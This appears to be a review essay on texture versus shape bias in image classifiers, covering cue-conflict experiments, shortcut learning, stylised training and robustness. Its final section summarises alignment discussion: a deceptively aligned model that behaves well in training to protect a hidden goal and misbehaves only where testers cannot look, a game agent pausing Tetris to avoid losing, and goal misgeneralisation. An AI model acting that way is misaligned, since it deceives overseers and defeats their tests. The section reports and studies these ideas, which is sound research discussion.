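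Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of coloured, textured shapes. In one training set, shape and texture were perfectly paired, so that every triangle, for example, had the same texture, and colour was irrelevant. In another, shape and colour were paired. The researchers then measured how well a linear classifier could recover each cue from the networks' upper layers. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier to recover than texture, which is the opposite of a texture bias.

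The same ranking held in untrained networks with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen concluded that a network tends to build on whichever useful cue is already easiest to extract. Their measure is indirect, because the cue that is easier to recover from a layer may not determine the network's answer when cues conflict. But they saw the same pattern in behaviour in a separate experiment without images, where a small network relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on a hard one that was right 90% of the time.

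Studies disagree about whether networks start out leaning toward shape. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of ResNet-50's internal responses encode shape and texture during training. The network was very sensitive to texture at first and then shifted toward shape, faster on SIN than on ImageNet. The two studies used different images and measures, and the choice of images matters a great deal.

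Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, drew ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles) and defined each class by a pair of them, such as a plus sign next to a blue circle. Either feature was enough to identify the class. After training a ResNet-18, they recombined the features and recorded which one determined the network's answer. The network preferred features that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed, and once size was accounted for, the network had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. The network was also less likely to use a feature if its colour varied from image to image.

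The size of the textured area also matters at test time. When Wolff and Wolff replaced the textured background of the original conflict images with white, the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. The two are easy to confuse in such experiments. Their images contained a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the correct label 90% of the time, so the cues were equally predictive but not perfectly correlated. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, and when the size difference was large enough, it favoured that object even if its colour was less predictive.

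They also derived this trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the factor by which cue $i$ is amplified in the input, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. Under some simplifying approximations, a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 80% of the time has $\mu \approx 0.84$. The network therefore favors the less reliable cue once that cue is amplified more than about 1.5 times as much as the other. A linear network has no such bias. The result fits the experiments, although it gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and real CNNs are much deeper.

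### The case for blaming the architecture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues the opposite, that texture bias is rooted in architecture and that more data or augmentation won't fix it. The evidence is a paired-cue experiment. Each training image was 28 pixels wide and contained either a striped square or a dotted circle, at a random size and position. When Kayyam then swapped the textures, a CNN, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network all classified the images by texture. All three also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

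The experiment refutes the idea that networks prefer texture only when it is the better predictor, because both cues were perfect predictors. It gives much weaker support to the idea that convolution causes the preference, since the fully connected network, which has no convolution or pooling, also followed texture. The stimuli also favour texture. In such small images, a square and a circle differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ throughout the interior. Wolff and Wolff's results suggest that texture should win under these conditions. Hermann and Lampinen used shapes up to 128 pixels across and found a preference for shape.

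Architecture did make a difference in one of Kayyam's networks. This CNN, which allows only sparse activity, made more use of shape with no change to the data, but the benefit disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images.

The accompanying paper, *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues more persuasively that apparent shape bias often reflects local fragments of contour rather than the structure of the whole object. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images barely improved ResNet-50's ability to use the arrangement of an object's parts. Better data may well change which cue a CNN follows when texture and shape conflict, without teaching it to recognise overall form.

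The paired-cue experiments suggest that the texture preference comes from both the data and the networks' inductive bias. Networks seem to favor cues that are easy to extract, and whether texture is such a cue depends on the images. In photographs it probably often is, since fur, for example, fills a cat's whole outline, looks similar from one cat to the next and is still visible after cropping. This is an inference because, as Hermann and Lampinen point out, nobody has controlled or measured how shape and texture relate to the labels in ImageNet itself.

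Comparisons between fields also suggest that the data matter. Burgert and colleagues found that networks rely on systematically different cues in ordinary photographs, medical images and remote sensing images.

### Shape bias in newer models

Hermann and colleagues found that among 16 high-performing ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. In *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023) confirmed the correlation across many more architectures and found considerable differences between families.

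The largest early jump in shape bias came in 2023, when Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. ViT-22B differed from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so we can't tell from its score which of these was responsible.

In vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, the wording of the question also affects the preference for texture or shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) found that these models tend to favour shape more than their image-processing components do on their own. Prompts could shift the answers, often more easily toward texture than toward shape. A shape-bias score for one of these models therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt.

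A much smaller network can match ViT-22B's score if its training imitates how human vision develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly grey, and gradually became normal, on a schedule based on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34%, while three versions of the schedule gave 70%, 83% and 90%. The 70% version was also slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%), but the 83% version was about four points less accurate.

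The contrast step had the largest effect. It splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and deletes the faint ones, which mostly removes texture and keeps the main structure of objects. On its own, it gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. The network made fewer shape choices when the researchers shuffled the same degradations in time, so the preference depends partly on what a network learns first, and not only on the overall mix of images.

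Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise large abstract shapes formed by the elements of a natural scene. Their most shape-biased network, trained on ImageNet, identified 36% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images identified only 14%, despite its high shape-bias score. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o identified 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, but both are now several generations old.

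## Why texture bias is called a shortcut, and whether shape is more robust

Geirhos and colleagues used the word "shortcut" only in passing in the original cue-conflict paper. They asked why a network should learn much else if textures are enough to classify ImageNet. Two years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and used the image of a cat with elephant skin as one of the main examples.

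### Stars, moons and four classes of rule

The paper explains the term with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers move the shapes to other positions, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their location instead of their appearance.

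The paper sorts decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before:

- **All possible rules.** Many of these are useless. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
- **Rules that fit the training pictures.** Some of them fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is overfitting.
- **Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind.** Here there are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller).
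- **The intended rule.** It also works on out-of-distribution pictures. Here it is the rule that goes by shape.

A shortcut works on new pictures like those in the training set but fails on out-of-distribution pictures where the intended rule succeeds. An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut, because the location rule and the shape rule both score well on it. Moving the objects shows whether a network relies on location, and varying their size shows whether it relies on pixel count. A network's design also affects whether it learns a shortcut. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have used location in this way.

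### Where the cat fits

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is the dataset, where features that are not part of an object or disease can still predict its label. If most training photographs of cows include grass, a network can detect grass instead of cows, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Similarly, a network for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

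The cat illustrates the other source, which is how a network combines features. Fur is an attribute of a cat, but the network treats it as if it defined the object and neglects the other attributes. The paper attributes this to discriminative learning, in which training rewards a classifier only for telling classes apart, so any feature that separates them is enough. The usual loss function makes this worse because once a simple feature gives confident correct answers, learning another does little to reduce the loss.

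Relying on texture is a less obvious shortcut than relying on grass to recognise cows, because real cows sometimes stand on beaches, while cats with elephant skin exist only in experiments. Calling texture a shortcut implies that designers intended the network to use shape instead, and that shape would generalise better.

The paper concedes that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but adds that people often have clear expectations and typically go by shape. It also says that human judgement isn't always the right target, since in medicine, for example, we may want a system that does better than people. ImageNet's labels don't settle the matter, because they give the right class for each photograph but not how to reach it. The coat may be the right thing to look at when two dog breeds have the same build.

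The two papers are also in some tension. The later paper says that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution, and it lists cue-conflict images among its promising tests. But the original experimenters had told participants that these images had no right or wrong answer. People answer "cat", but treating that as the correct answer requires a further assumption.

### What training on stylised images improved

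Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape generalises better than texture by comparing four ResNet-50s on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, locating objects in Pascal VOC photographs, and classifying the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, which cover 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression. Higher scores are better on the first two tasks, and lower error is better on the third.

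| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on both kinds of image clearly helped. The researchers attributed this to the more shape-based representation, noting that rain, snow and noise distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

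The network trained only on stylised images is a problem for this explanation, because it has an 81% shape bias yet detects objects no better than the ordinary network and has a slightly higher corruption error. It handles noise better (71.2 against 79.8 for Gaussian noise) but does worse on out-of-focus images (88.8 against 74.7) and much worse on changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6). These figures somewhat understate its robustness. The network already makes many more mistakes on clean photographs, so a similar total error means that corruption adds fewer mistakes. In the researchers' own tests with noise, reduced contrast and other distortions, it did better than the ordinary network on almost everything except blur.

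The gains from joint training could also have other causes. The combined training set is twice as large, and the most accurate network then trained for 60 more passes through ImageNet. An improvement of 0.59 percentage points could easily come from the extra training.

The network trained on stylised images had the right class among its top five answers for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of stylised images. The 16.4% figure is sound evidence that features learned from ordinary photographs fail when texture changes. The 82.6% figure is much weaker evidence that shape features transfer to unfamiliar images, because the network trained on stylised images started from ImageNet-trained weights and so had already been trained on ordinary photographs.

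### Separating shape bias from stylisation

Stylising an image makes texture useless, but it also adds a great deal of variety to the training set. Either could explain the gain in robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) set out to separate the two in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*

They used a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes. To encourage the networks to use shape without stylising anything, they converted the photographs into edge maps, which keep the outlines and remove the texture. They also applied styles to the edge maps, and blended those stylised edges half and half with the original photographs. Every network except the baseline trained first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary images. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy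 don't distort the comparison.

The shape and texture columns below count answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The last column averages over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
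| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Robustness increased with stylisation rather than with the number of shape answers. Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Adding styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. The most robust network, trained on the blend, gave only 22 shape answers.

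Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation is a strong form of data augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. They suggest that because the training images vary widely in appearance but still resemble natural photographs, the network has to learn features that persist despite this variation, whether or not those features are shapes. Stylising photographs with other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings, so paintings aren't essential.

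The ranking of the networks by shape bias depends on the measure. By the usual shape-bias score, the network trained on stylised photographs scores 94% (34 of 36) and the edge-map network only 75% (46 of 61). The conclusion still holds, because the edge-map network is far more shape-biased than the baseline, which scores 22%, but no more robust, and the most robust network has an intermediate score of 63%.

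A further experiment suggests that robust features are present even after ordinary training. The researchers froze every filter in the baseline network and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%, and retraining on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The blur result is not a fair test of robustness, since the network was tested on the same corruption it was retrained on. But the filters had not changed, so they must already have detected the useful features, which the network had given too little weight.

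This is good evidence against the idea that a higher shape-bias score makes a network robust, but weaker evidence about shape in the human sense. A network trained on edge maps may well have learned short pieces of contour, which noise or blur can damage as easily as fur texture. A network that used the arrangement of the whole object might do better, but these experiments did not include one.

### Shape bias and robustness in other networks

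Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found that the more shape-biased networks were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite among 16 high-performing networks whose architectures differed. Both results can be right if better architectures raise both accuracy and shape bias.

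In out-of-distribution tests of networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate correlation with accuracy on sketches, paintings and other renditions, and none with robustness to corruption. The correlation with sketches is unsurprising because a sketch has none of the textures of an ImageNet photograph, so a network has little besides shape to use.

Only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet networks confidently misclassify, and the best of them had a shape bias of just 17%. This is hard to reconcile with Hoak and colleagues' view that texture bias explains these errors. These results are all correlational, and a training method can change many things at once, but if shape bias were a major cause of robustness, the correlation should have been clearer across 48 networks.

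Adversarially trained networks need separate treatment. Adversarial training protects a network against tiny alterations designed to mislead it. For each image $x$ with label $y$, an algorithm searches a set $P$ of small alterations for the $\Delta$ that most increases the network's loss $L$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\Delta \in P} L(\theta, x+\Delta, y)\right].$$

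Nothing in the formula mentions shape, yet Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found that this procedure raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70%. They then tested both networks on altered versions of photographs that both had classified correctly. These are the accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained |
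|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 56.9% | 48.8% |
| Shuffled patches | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Stylised | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The shape-biased network does better on images altered to remove texture and worse on images altered to remove layout. It is also worse overall on common corruptions, which damage both. GoogLeNet also got worse on ImageNet-C, but AlexNet improved from 35.1% to 44.9%. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training mostly produces smoother filters, which block fine noise. These filters probably block fine texture too, and if so, the shape preference is partly a side effect of discarding detail.

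Gavrikov and Keuper found that more shape bias is not always better, even among adversarially trained networks. Their networks did best on renditions and adversarial attacks when the shape bias was around 50%, and worse when it was higher or lower.

The table fits a principle Geirhos and colleagues state in the shortcut paper, that a network generalises to shifted data only if the features it uses are still present after the shift. Texture looks like the shortcut when we test on silhouettes, but a rule based on global shape fails when we test on shuffled patches. Calling silhouettes the fair test assumes that the network should use shape, so the second claim behind the label depends on the first. Testing on ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise doesn't require that assumption, and a higher shape bias has not reliably helped there.

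### From a classifier's feature to an agent's goal

Researchers also discuss texture bias in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They use it as a well-measured example of a network learning something its designers had not planned, and as evidence that networks and people have different inductive biases.

One such discussion followed *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted online (evhub, 2022). A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. Hubinger argues that it would behave the same in training as a model with the right goal, so the training data can't determine which of the two we get, and the outcome depends on inductive bias.

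The talk illustrates this with an example from Ajeya Cotra, in which a network is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Either colour or form would have worked in training. Hermann and Lampinen found colour easier to extract than shape, but Hubinger's claim that the network always follows colour is too strong, because in Wolff and Wolff's experiments a network's preferences reversed when the features changed size.

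In the comments, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that texture bias has more to do with data than with ease of learning, and attributed it to random cropping. Random cropping does contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained without it still favoured texture. Hubinger replied that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive bias matters more, because neither determines the learned rule without the other. His view agrees with the experiments in which two cues predict the label equally well.

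Hubinger added that people and networks must share some preference for simple rules, since both often generalise well, but that this preference alone does not produce alignment. On this view, even a very large overlap in inductive biases would not be enough to produce it, so evidence that networks come to see more like people would not refute the argument.

Another reply is that the problem fades with scale, as ViT-22B's high shape bias suggests. More data alone doesn't have this effect. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images and found a shape bias of 21%, the same as the baseline.

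*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a closer parallel to an agent's goal, taken from a video game. An agent was trained to collect a gold coin that was always at the edge of the screen, but it learned to go right instead. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

This case is much like the texture case. Two rules earn the same score in training, so we can't tell from the score why the learner picks one over the other, and only a test that separates the rules shows which it picked. The remedies are also similar. Moving the coin around in training makes "go right" a less reliable rule, just as stylising images makes texture a less reliable cue. Both systems also generalise competently in an unintended direction. ResNet-50 still recognises elephant skin on a cat, and the agent is still good at reaching the right-hand side.

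The "go right" shortcut differs from texture bias because the coin's position is an accident of the level design, so following it is more like relying on the grass behind a cow than on the cow's fur. An agent also keeps acting on its mistake, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake ends with a wrong label. Some agents' shortcuts come from a faulty reward instead. Geirhos and colleagues include a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, which satisfied its reward. ImageNet training rewards the right answer, and texture is one way of reaching it.

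The analogy is weakest for deception. In the path Hubinger considers most likely, a model first picks up rough proxies for its training objective, of which texture is a fair example. The model then learns that it is in training, acquires a long-term goal, and behaves well to protect that goal. Nothing in an image classifier corresponds to those later steps. ResNet-50 cannot recognise a test and has no reason to behave differently in one, so Geirhos's group could expose its texture preference with a single odd picture. When a commenter asked why developers couldn't catch a deceptive model by testing it on unfamiliar data, Hubinger answered that such a model might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot produce.
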